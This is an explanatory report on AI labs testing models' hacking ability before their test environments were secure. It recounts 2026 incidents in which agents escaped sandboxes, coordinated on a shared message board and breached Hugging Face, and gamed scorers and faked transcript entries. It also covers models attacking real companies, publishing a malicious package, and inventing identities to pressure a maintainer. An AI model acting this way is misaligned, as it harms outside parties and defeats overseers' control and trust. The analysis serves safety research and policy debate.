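# Whether AI Labs Should Train and Test Models for Hacking Before Their Test Environments Are Secure

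## How and why labs test models for hacking ability

Offensive cyber capability is a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, or to carry out an attack made of many such steps. The companies that build the most advanced AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, measure this ability before they release a model, and often during training. Government bodies do the same, notably the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which gets access to some models before launch. They use capability evaluations, which test what a model can do at its best rather than what it does in normal use. To evaluate hacking, testers give the model a computer system to attack and see how far it gets.

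In a hacking test, the model should attack a stand-in system that belongs to the tester. In 2026 several tests reached real companies and people, most prominently in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The intrusion intensified the debate over whether labs should train and test models for hacking before their test environments are secure.

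### One test from start to finish

Zero Energy is the hardest of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising or testing attacks. It imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and it took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a run roughly as follows.

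The model starts on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, that can reach the company's network but has no login for it. The model is instructed to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows machines and prove it by retrieving the top administrator's password in the scrambled form stored on the network, but it is given no method for doing so.

From there the model works as an agent. Software called a scaffold runs each command the model writes, returns the output and prompts it for the next command. This loop can run for a very long time without human involvement. AISI reported that two OpenAI models formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments on them and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens (fragments of text a model reads and writes), at a cost of $168. Scoring takes no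 judgement because the password is either right or wrong. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts.

These tests take place in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside it. The sandbox is one part of containment, which means all the technical limits on what a model can reach during training or testing. The strictest limit is an air gap, the physical separation of a computer system from all outside networks. OpenAI's environment before July was far less strict. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a setup that gave agents a computer with a command line, a browser and a way to install software, and that controlled the network boundary separately. Some workloads were supposed to run without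 internet or tools, while others needed limited access. Gold's *What went wrong* reports that Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, also told CNN that the sandbox still had some network access. An agent that writes software needs a way to get software packages.

Any one barrier can fail, so security engineers aim for defence in depth, which means using several protective layers so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. One of these layers is usually monitoring, in which people and automated systems review a model's actions and reasoning to detect trouble in time to stop it.

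### Puzzles, exploits and ranges

Capture-the-flag puzzles began as contests among human hackers. Players exploit a vulnerable server to retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. A computer can grade the result by comparing two strings, which helps testers who have only a short time with a model before launch. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained why the institute adopted the format and then began to outgrow it. Many people have played the public puzzles, which gives testers a ready-made human baseline but also means that solutions circulate online. Most puzzles involve only Linux servers. Their networks are flat, so every machine can reach every other, and false trails are rare. Hardly any include realistic monitoring by defenders, although Ghanem would probably want to check a model's skill at evading detection first.

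Exploit-writing benchmarks give a model a known vulnerability, or flaw in a program, and test whether it can write an exploit, which is working code that uses the flaw to cause a breach. This has long been hard even for specialists. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks built from real, known vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chromium-based browsers such as Chrome, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but by default not the patch. It then has two hours to produce an exploit that runs code with unauthorised privileges. Testers can switch standard defences on or off for each task to measure how much each one hinders a model.

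Scoring has two stages. The first checks whether the agent obtained a flag that only a successful exploit of the target should be able to reach. A second AI agent then reads the record of the attempt to check that the first agent used the intended flaw rather than an easier way in. This second stage guards against reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. According to Gold, AISI found that every frontier model it had recently tested tried to cheat at least some of the time.

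Governments use the exploit-writing format too. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American assessment, used ExploitBench, a separate benchmark with a similar name. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model later scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the model's training data, so it tested Astra on 20 more recent browser flaws. Although this test was built on known flaws, Astra also found and used two zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about and hasn't fixed. These were in software that people use, and OpenAI had to start reporting them to the maintainers.

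Cyber ranges such as Zero Energy most closely resemble a real attack. They can mix operating systems, divide the network into segments, and measure effects beyond retrieving a string. They are also hard to build because, according to Ghanem, most people who know how are busy defending real networks. The field is moving towards them anyway. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that by the end of 2025 his firm considered the public benchmarks "totally saturated". Slater has an interest in saying so because he sells AI-driven security testing, but the scores below support his claim.

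More realistic tests are harder to contain because they give the agent more it can use. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) records that AISI at one point gave agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. Whether a test needs internet access is a separate dispute.

### Why the safeguards come off

Commercial models normally reach the public with two kinds of safeguard. Developers train the model to refuse to help with attacks, and classifiers, which are separate programs that inspect requests and answers, block much of what gets past the refusals. Safeguards-off testing reduces the refusals and disables the classifiers to measure the model's underlying ability. The ExploitGym experiments and Zero Energy both ran this way.

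OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, says an evaluation should approximate everything a determined adversary could get out of the model. Evaluators therefore use the strongest settings, the best available scaffold and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. The framework still treats any single result as a lower bound, because somebody may later build a better scaffold.

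This reasoning seems right, if incomplete. Safeguards do fail. On OpenAI's own set of jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals), GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent of requests and Astra refused 91.5 per cent. A lab that tested only the safeguarded version would learn how well the safeguards worked, but rather little about what an attacker could do with the model after getting past them.

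But the safeguards that stop a malicious user also help restrain the model itself. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI measured how often models on ExploitGym tasks went after the surrounding infrastructure. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public product's instructions and scaffold. The figure comes from OpenAI's own early experiments, but a drop is hardly surprising. Testing with safeguards off puts the model into the sandbox in its least restrained state, so containment depends mostly on the sandbox.

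### What the scores decide

At OpenAI the results go into a report for an internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether the model has crossed one of two thresholds and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. The scores inform that judgement without settling it. For cybersecurity the 2025 framework defines the thresholds like this:

| Level | What the model can do | What follows |
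|---|---|---|
| High | Removes existing bottlenecks to hacking at scale, by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Stronger security controls; safeguards against misuse before outside release; safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company |
| Critical | With tools, finds and builds working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems, with no human help; or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets, start to finish, from a high-level goal alone | Further development halts until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

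In the framework's entry for High, OpenAI already warned in April 2025 that a model able to get around sandboxing or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. OpenAI left the Critical standard unspecified, writing that it had no model at that level and expected to update the framework before it had one.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and that it was pausing internal work on the model that did not meet new security requirements. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported a two-week pause in some training, with the largest planned run still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August and formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. The test results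 determined how OpenAI continued developing the model as well as whether it could sell it.

### Training happens in the same place

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the lab adjusts it towards whatever earned a high score. Each attempt is much like a test, in that the model gets a task, some tools and a sandbox, and its work is scored automatically. At OpenAI, training and testing also shared underlying hardware and software. The incident report describes one research environment that supplied isolated containers (small self-enclosed computing spaces) for both, so a weakness in that environment affected both.

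Cheating may well do more harm in training than in testing. A model that cheats on a test gives the lab a misleading score, but if cheating raises its score in training, the lab has taught it to cheat. OpenAI's review of one training run behind the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion found that the model made more out-of-bounds probes of its surroundings as the run went on, and that such probing had sometimes earned reward. This can happen even when the task doesn't involve hacking, because a model that already has the skill can use it when a routine office task goes wrong. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) therefore called for stronger containment at all stages of training.

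### How fast the ability has grown

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that the company's models improved on capture-the-flag puzzles from 27 per cent in August 2025 (GPT-5) to 76 per cent that November (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max).

In May 2026 the best model on ExploitGym, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157 of the 898 tasks, or about 17 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120. By November OpenAI's specialised GPT-6 Cyber had reached 48.5 per cent, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. The two results may not be directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues enforced a two-hour limit, whereas OpenAI has run the benchmark with very large reasoning budgets, which may explain some of the gain. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in August that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by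 any model, so the highest achievable score may be nearer 78 per cent than 100.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI range that simulated a small, weakly defended company network. The newest result, from 1 December, is on Zero Energy, a later AISI range with much stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had expected models to take much longer to solve it.

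The result has limits. No human defenders were on duty, AISI had turned off one important Windows protection for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. These limits are reasons to doubt that the models would break into a bank with a well-staffed security team, but they are much less reassuring about a test sandbox, which may also have no security team watching it in real time.

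### Four different acts

Arguments about "dangerous hacking models" tend to conflate four things a lab can do: train a model in a way that makes it better at hacking, measure that ability, use the model for practical work inside the company, and release it to outsiders. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) makes nearly the same distinctions, but it groups training and testing into a single research stage, followed by internal and then external deployment, with different protections for each stage.

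Labs can test a model for hacking ability without releasing it, and they can release some models more widely than others. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the broad release of Astra in September with added protections. In November, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, only to a small group of vetted customers, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Careful release rules would not have protected Hugging Face, because the harm happened during a test.

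The dispute is over whether a lab must show that its environment will contain a model before it runs training likely to make the model better at hacking, or before it tests the model's hacking ability with safeguards off. A lab can show this with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to proceed. How much containment is enough depends on how capable the model is, but the lab has to choose the containment before the test measures that capability.

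## Cases in 2026 where tests reached real systems

Between late May and early July 2026, OpenAI received three warnings that the containment in its research environment was too weak. It continued each time, once after making repairs. Most of this account comes from the technical report that OpenAI, the party at fault, published on 26 August. Outside investigators examined one part of the events.

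### OpenAI, from the first warning to the breach

The incident began in training on 8 May, when an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online, although it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to get online through the server that supplied software packages, one of the few things it could reach, but failed. Four days later another agent, which needed a different missing file, left a note on the same server asking for it. Other agents found the notes and wrote their own. Over the following weeks, agents in supposedly separate environments used the server as a message board to trade requests and information. They could do this without breaking anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login to the server.

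On 26 May, agents found a way to reach the open internet through the package server. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI noticed the message board and some unauthorized internet access. Training continued, and the research model that later led the attack on Hugging Face did part of its training while the board and the unauthorized connection were available.

By late June, agents were using the same server during ExploitGym runs. On 26 June, some of them used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator access to it. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. The staff who investigated traced it, largely correctly, to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the server to leave each other messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

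This decision is hard to blame on ignorance, because the staff knew that models under test were doing things on shared infrastructure that the test didn't call for. They apparently didn't know yet that the agents had administrator rights. The run continued for another week, and OpenAI looked again only because the volume of agent activity crashed the package server late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found an unauthorised user account, add-on software that let the agents run their own commands, and other signs that agents had taken full control of the server. They shut it down and revoked the agents' credentials. By early the next morning they had a rebuilt server running with the known weaknesses fixed. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software.

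According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at that point that the message board existed or why it mattered, even though two groups of staff had already come across it.

OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, after closing the security holes it knew about. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, but at 00:06 GMT on 8 July an agent reached a public website through a hole OpenAI had not known about.

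On 9 July an agent took full control of the virtual machine that enclosed its sandbox. A second agent did the same, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it until it got round them through the package server. The next day an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins exposed in a public dataset and posted them on a new message board. Agents began extracting data from Hugging Face's production systems early on 11 July and were running their own commands there by the afternoon. They went from one compromised machine to administrator-level access across several of the company's computing clusters in less than 13 hours. The intrusion lasted until 13 July.

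Hugging Face noticed the attack first and disclosed a security incident on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert about a different attack, by agents on OpenAI's research infrastructure, led OpenAI to its own models. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July.

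Staff received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and let the run continue. OpenAI has since introduced monitoring of models' reasoning, which it believes would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be so, but the team might still have let the run continue after being paged.

### The damage, and what training had rewarded

By OpenAI's count, agents ran code on 41 of the production "workers" that process datasets for Hugging Face. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They also took users' private data, including a 731-megabyte file from another hacking benchmark, and copied some private material into public repositories. One agent changed a private source repository and proposed merging the change, but the proposal was closed without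 being merged.

Other parties suffered smaller intrusions. Agents stored stolen credentials and attack tools in somebody's account at a company that OpenAI doesn't name. They also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and launched part of the attack from there. Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

OpenAI says its customers' data and products were unaffected, but the agents did reach its research infrastructure. On 19 July they took over parts of the company's computing cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. These included credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A different unreleased model, from the same family as Astra, drove some of that day's activity, so the behaviour was not limited to one prototype.

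OpenAI found cases in which training had rewarded out-of-bounds probing. One task asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and earned a reward for the perfect match. Another task asked an agent to give a post on a practice social media site a particular update time, which the site offered no way to set. The agent took full control of its machine, changed the time from there, and also earned a reward.

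In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly flat, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those passing on data the recipient shouldn't have had, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this grew out of legitimate teamwork training, in which models use an official tool to divide up a job and share results.

This is good evidence that training reinforced the relevant habits, but weaker evidence of how much those habits contributed to the July attack, because OpenAI identifies two other causes. The first is that OpenAI let agents work for far longer than its public products do, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the message board. The second is ExploitGym's unsolved tasks, which make up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

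### What METR and Redwood Research found

Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI in late July and August. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs the week of 7 to 13 July from about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the main message board.

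OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Roughly 1,200 of them found the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public with safeguards.

The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and when the investigators picked 30 agents at random, nine had at some point done work that traced back to that agent. Agents adopted conventions for claiming jobs and vetoing risky actions. Some recruited agents that had little working time left, pressing them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own scores but might help the others. Agents sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict, but Wijk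 and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that no agent of similar ability would have reached alone.

OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree about what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks so they could cheat. Wijk and colleagues say they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents could produce a valid flag for any of their tasks. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper, so they expected the second scoring stage to check their transcripts and fail them. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show them how to fool that stage.

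The investigators' version seems better supported. An agent that can already generate the flag has little reason to steal it, and many agents were confident that their task had no legitimate solution. This version is also more troubling, because keeping answer keys off the internet would remove the motive OpenAI describes but wouldn't stop agents from trying to manipulate the scoring. Wijk and colleagues add that the agents were wrong about the scorer, which would mean that some 700 agents attacked a real company to defeat a check OpenAI wasn't running.

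Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. The agents joined anyway, because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in.

Agents also tried to falsify their own records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained faked entries in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the fakes the investigators found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned the automated scorer rather than human reviewers. More careful fakes would have been harder to spot, and Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out having missed some.

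OpenAI gave the investigators transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free computing credit. They estimate that they saw slightly more than 90 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, but they couldn't question the research model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it removed some context about how the model was trained. The agreed scope excluded the events in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the company's response. So nobody outside OpenAI has checked, for example, its account of the decision on 27 June.

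The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they had to rely on AI agents to search it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying, but they saw that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including of root causes in training, could take weeks or months.

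### Anthropic's review

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic started searching its own records for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases of unauthorised access to real organisations among 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. The three cases comprised six runs, because four runs of the same test had attacked the same company.

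All three cases happened during capture-the-flag tests built by an outside firm, Irregular. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Neither company had realised that the machines were in fact connected to the internet. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

In the case with four runs, Irregular's fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke into it. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs the model eventually recognised that the company was real, but this never led it to stop the attack. Anthropic's later assessment adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, so the harm appears worse than it did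 in July.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. To get the email address it needed for a PyPI account, it looked for a phone number and money to pay for the number, then settled on a free email service. PyPI's automated security checks removed the package after about an hour, but it had already run on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

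In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic identified all three cases on 24 July, although the earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations it reached before publishing had not noticed the break-ins. Without OpenAI's disclosure, these break-ins might well have stayed unknown, and other labs that haven't searched their records could have undiscovered break-ins too.

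Anthropic's first scan also missed a set of runs with internet access, which the company found in August while assembling transcripts for a planned METR investigation. These included a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic disclosed in September. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system. According to Anthropic, the model did so after it had been unable to abandon its task. The four cases involved seven runs in total. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

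The September assessment also corrected Anthropic's July explanation, which had described the cases as closer to an operational failure than a model failure because Claude's written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. The company now thinks it took that reasoning too much at face value. Its researchers reran the Mythos 5 case from various points with altered evidence. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model admitted more readily that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

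In July, the research model looked like the encouraging exception because it had stopped on its own. It kept attacking in most of the reruns, so the earlier stop may have been luck.

The open connection still mattered. Anthropic believes that none of these cases would have occurred if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. That is consistent with its statement that a well-behaved model should have stopped anyway.

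### One testing firm, three labs

OpenAI was also a customer of Irregular. On 29 July the firm told OpenAI that OpenAI's models, too, had been able to reach the internet during capture-the-flag tests that were supposed to be offline. In one test a model broke into a real website that had the same name as the fictional target, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) also reported. This case is separate from the Hugging Face case and much smaller.

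Meta's case became public on 6 August. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cited unnamed people who said that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company during a test with Irregular. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026) and told Gizmodo that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access. Only one of the unnamed people said that the model had changed the company's internal systems.

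Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes Irregular saying that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". That seems a fair description of how the models got online, since they didn't have to escape from anything. But labs hire outside testers partly to get an independent check, and here one firm's mistake exposed the models of three competing labs, none of which caught it before a model had broken into somebody's systems.

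Meta and Anthropic also assign blame differently. Meta blamed Irregular. Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and acknowledged that either firm could have caught the problem by checking the connections or watching the logs. It said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own.

### The UK institute's open connection

AISI deliberately gave its agents the internet access a real attacker would have. Its *Incident Report* adds that the agents needed this access to download tools. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. In 10 of those runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July.

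The most serious case was an attempt to add malicious code to a public open-source project. An agent running on Mythos 5 researched the project's volunteer maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run harmful code. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says that some actions had a limited effect and that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

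On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff stopped every run within an hour, much faster than OpenAI or Anthropic did. But the monitoring wasn't designed to watch the test, and the agents had been active for up to three days.

Task difficulty contributed to the behaviour here, as it had at OpenAI. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the agent's limits. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted the same way when they had everything they needed. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because that had seemed unnecessary with earlier models.

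The first of these actions came four days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach and two days after Anthropic halted its own cyber evaluations. AISI concedes that it had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier generations of models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

### Three ways for a test to reach the outside world

The cases differ in what went wrong with the connection to the internet:

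| What went wrong | Case | Who noticed first, and how long it took | Who was harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models broke a barrier | OpenAI's ExploitGym runs, July | Hugging Face, within 5 days of the first breach; OpenAI's own alert came after 8 days and the link to Hugging Face after 9 | Hugging Face and some of its users; a Modal customer; the holder of an account at an unnamed company; OpenAI |
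| Testers wrongly believed the environment was closed | Anthropic at Irregular: early Opus 4.6, January | Anthropic, after about seven months | At least one outside organisation |
| Testers wrongly believed the environment was closed | Anthropic at Irregular: Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model, from April | Anthropic, after about three months for the earliest; PyPI's automated checks had removed the malicious package within about an hour | Three organisations; 15 systems ran the malicious package |
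| Testers wrongly believed the environment was closed | OpenAI at Irregular | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | The owner of a real website |
| Testers wrongly believed the environment was closed | Meta at Irregular: Muse Spark 1.1 | The Information published the first report, on 6 August | One company |
| Testers deliberately left the internet open | AISI's cyber ranges, July | AISI, after up to three days | No resulting harm found; agents targeted software maintainers and other GitHub users |

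Requiring a secure test environment means something different in each of these situations. Where testers wrongly believed that the environment was closed, they needed to check whether it was. They could have done so without predicting what the model could do, and the models involved mostly got into their victims' systems by well-known methods. OpenAI faced a much harder problem because its agents found zero-days in the package server, and an ordinary check for open connections would have found nothing wrong. At AISI, the connection worked as staff intended, but they misjudged what a model would do with it.

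One lab can fail in more than one of these ways. In May, some agents in OpenAI's research environment had permission to use the web through a controlled service. On 26 May, they misused this access to find exposed Hugging Face logins, which they used to create a repository and a relay on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July breach, when other agents broke into Hugging Face more than six weeks later.

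### Why nobody can compare the rates

Anthropic had three cases in 141,006 runs, or about 2 per 100,000. AISI's figure was 10 runs out of 122, or about 8 per cent. The two rates measure different things, so they are not directly comparable, even though AISI's is almost 4,000 times as high.

The first figure is based on cases and the second on runs. Anthropic's three cases involved six runs, so its rate per run is about 4 per 100,000, which halves the gap. More importantly, Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, whereas AISI counted any unsanctioned action against a real person or organisation, including failed attempts. AISI's count might have been close to zero under Anthropic's criterion, and Anthropic's could only have risen under AISI's.

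The models also had different opportunities to reach real systems. All of AISI's 122 runs had an open internet connection. Anthropic's 141,006 runs met a much looser condition, that the model *could* have obtained internet access, and Anthropic says that most of its cyber evaluations use environments with no connection. A run in which the model couldn't get out, or solved an easy puzzle in ten minutes, is almost no evidence of what it would do with a hard task and an open connection, but including it still lowers the measured rate.

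The fourth Anthropic case came from outside the original 141,006 runs, so it would be wrong to add it to the other three and divide by that number. Dividing all seven runs by the 481 million transcripts in the wider search gives about 1.5 per 100 million, but most of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking. Neither number is very useful for estimating risk.

AISI's 8 per cent is also an average over models with very different rates, so it depends on the mix of models tested. Mythos 5 accounted for 9 of the 10 runs, or about 21 per cent of the 43 runs in which AISI used it. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other, out of 35 runs, and the remaining five models had none in a combined 44 runs.

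Even the figure for Mythos 5 is uncertain, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using the accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. AISI says the 19 actions came mostly from one sustained line of activity. If the runs had been independent, 10 out of 122 would be consistent with a true rate between roughly 4 and 14 per cent, but the dependence between them makes the real range wider. The same problem is far worse at OpenAI, where 700 agents joined what was in effect a single attack.

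A fair comparison would give different models the same task and access, and count the same outcome. Anthropic has tried this with a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. That suggests some improvement between models, but the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test.

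## The case for securing the test environment first

When OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July, its agents found a new way out within a day. A containment-first rule would have required OpenAI to show beforehand that the environment would hold. The argument for such a rule runs roughly as follows:

1. When a lab turns off a model's safeguards, the test environment becomes the main barrier between the model and everybody else.
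2. The test measures the model's ability to defeat barriers of that kind.
3. If the barrier fails, the harm falls on outsiders who never agreed to take part.
4. Waiting for better containment costs less than a serious escape.
5. Therefore, a lab should have to show that its containment will hold before it starts.

Few people have made the whole argument in one place. Researchers, security practitioners and politicians have argued for parts of it, and some who accept the premises would not require labs to wait until their test environments are secure.

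### The environment as the main barrier

OpenAI deliberately ran the July test with the classifiers off and said it relied on a highly isolated environment. The design company ZURB calls the test environment "the only wall left", and Forrester, a research and advisory firm, describes the isolation as a way to offset the reduced refusals.

A model can decline to attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes agents that read the message board, judged the activity unethical and left. But Wijk and colleagues found that most agents on the board joined in, so a lab can hardly count on refusals.

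Monitoring could have been another barrier. Testers have to turn off a classifier that blocks attack code, because it would change the score, but they can leave on a system that reads the model's reasoning and alerts staff, since it affects the result only if somebody steps in. OpenAI had such monitors but did not run them on these evaluations. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models also ran without the safety monitoring used on public versions. Without monitoring, the labs relied on their sandboxes more than the tests required. Alan Chan, a research fellow at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that missing safeguards inside labs were potentially a factor in some recent incidents, though he didn't name one.

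### Testing the ability to break out

A sandbox may in effect get weaker as the model inside it gets better at hacking. For example, some ExploitGym tasks use flaws in the Linux kernel, which many sandboxes rely on to keep programs apart. A model that does well on those tasks is probably also better at getting out of those sandboxes.

Forrester criticizes OpenAI for treating the sandbox as reliable while pushing models to defeat obstacles. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), a review of research and incident reports, makes the more general point that the test environment is part of the security boundary. A high benchmark score measures the model's performance but doesn't show how well the containment worked.

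This premise is much less convincing for physical barriers, because skill at finding software flaws is of little use when there is no network connection. In AFP's *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026), Gang Wang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suggested cutting the internet connection entirely. Stella Biderman of the AI research group EleutherAI called for air-gapped networks, and Alspach's *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* reports similar advice from security experts. The premise therefore supports using a different kind of barrier at least as much as it supports waiting. In the tests built by Irregular, the models didn't have to defeat any barrier.

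### Harm to people outside the test

Hugging Face never agreed to be a target in OpenAI's test, and the volunteer maintainer whom an agent pressed to accept malicious code during AISI's tests never agreed to be one either. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) quotes a warning that letting a model loose on the internet "has a blast radius" and could affect people's lives.

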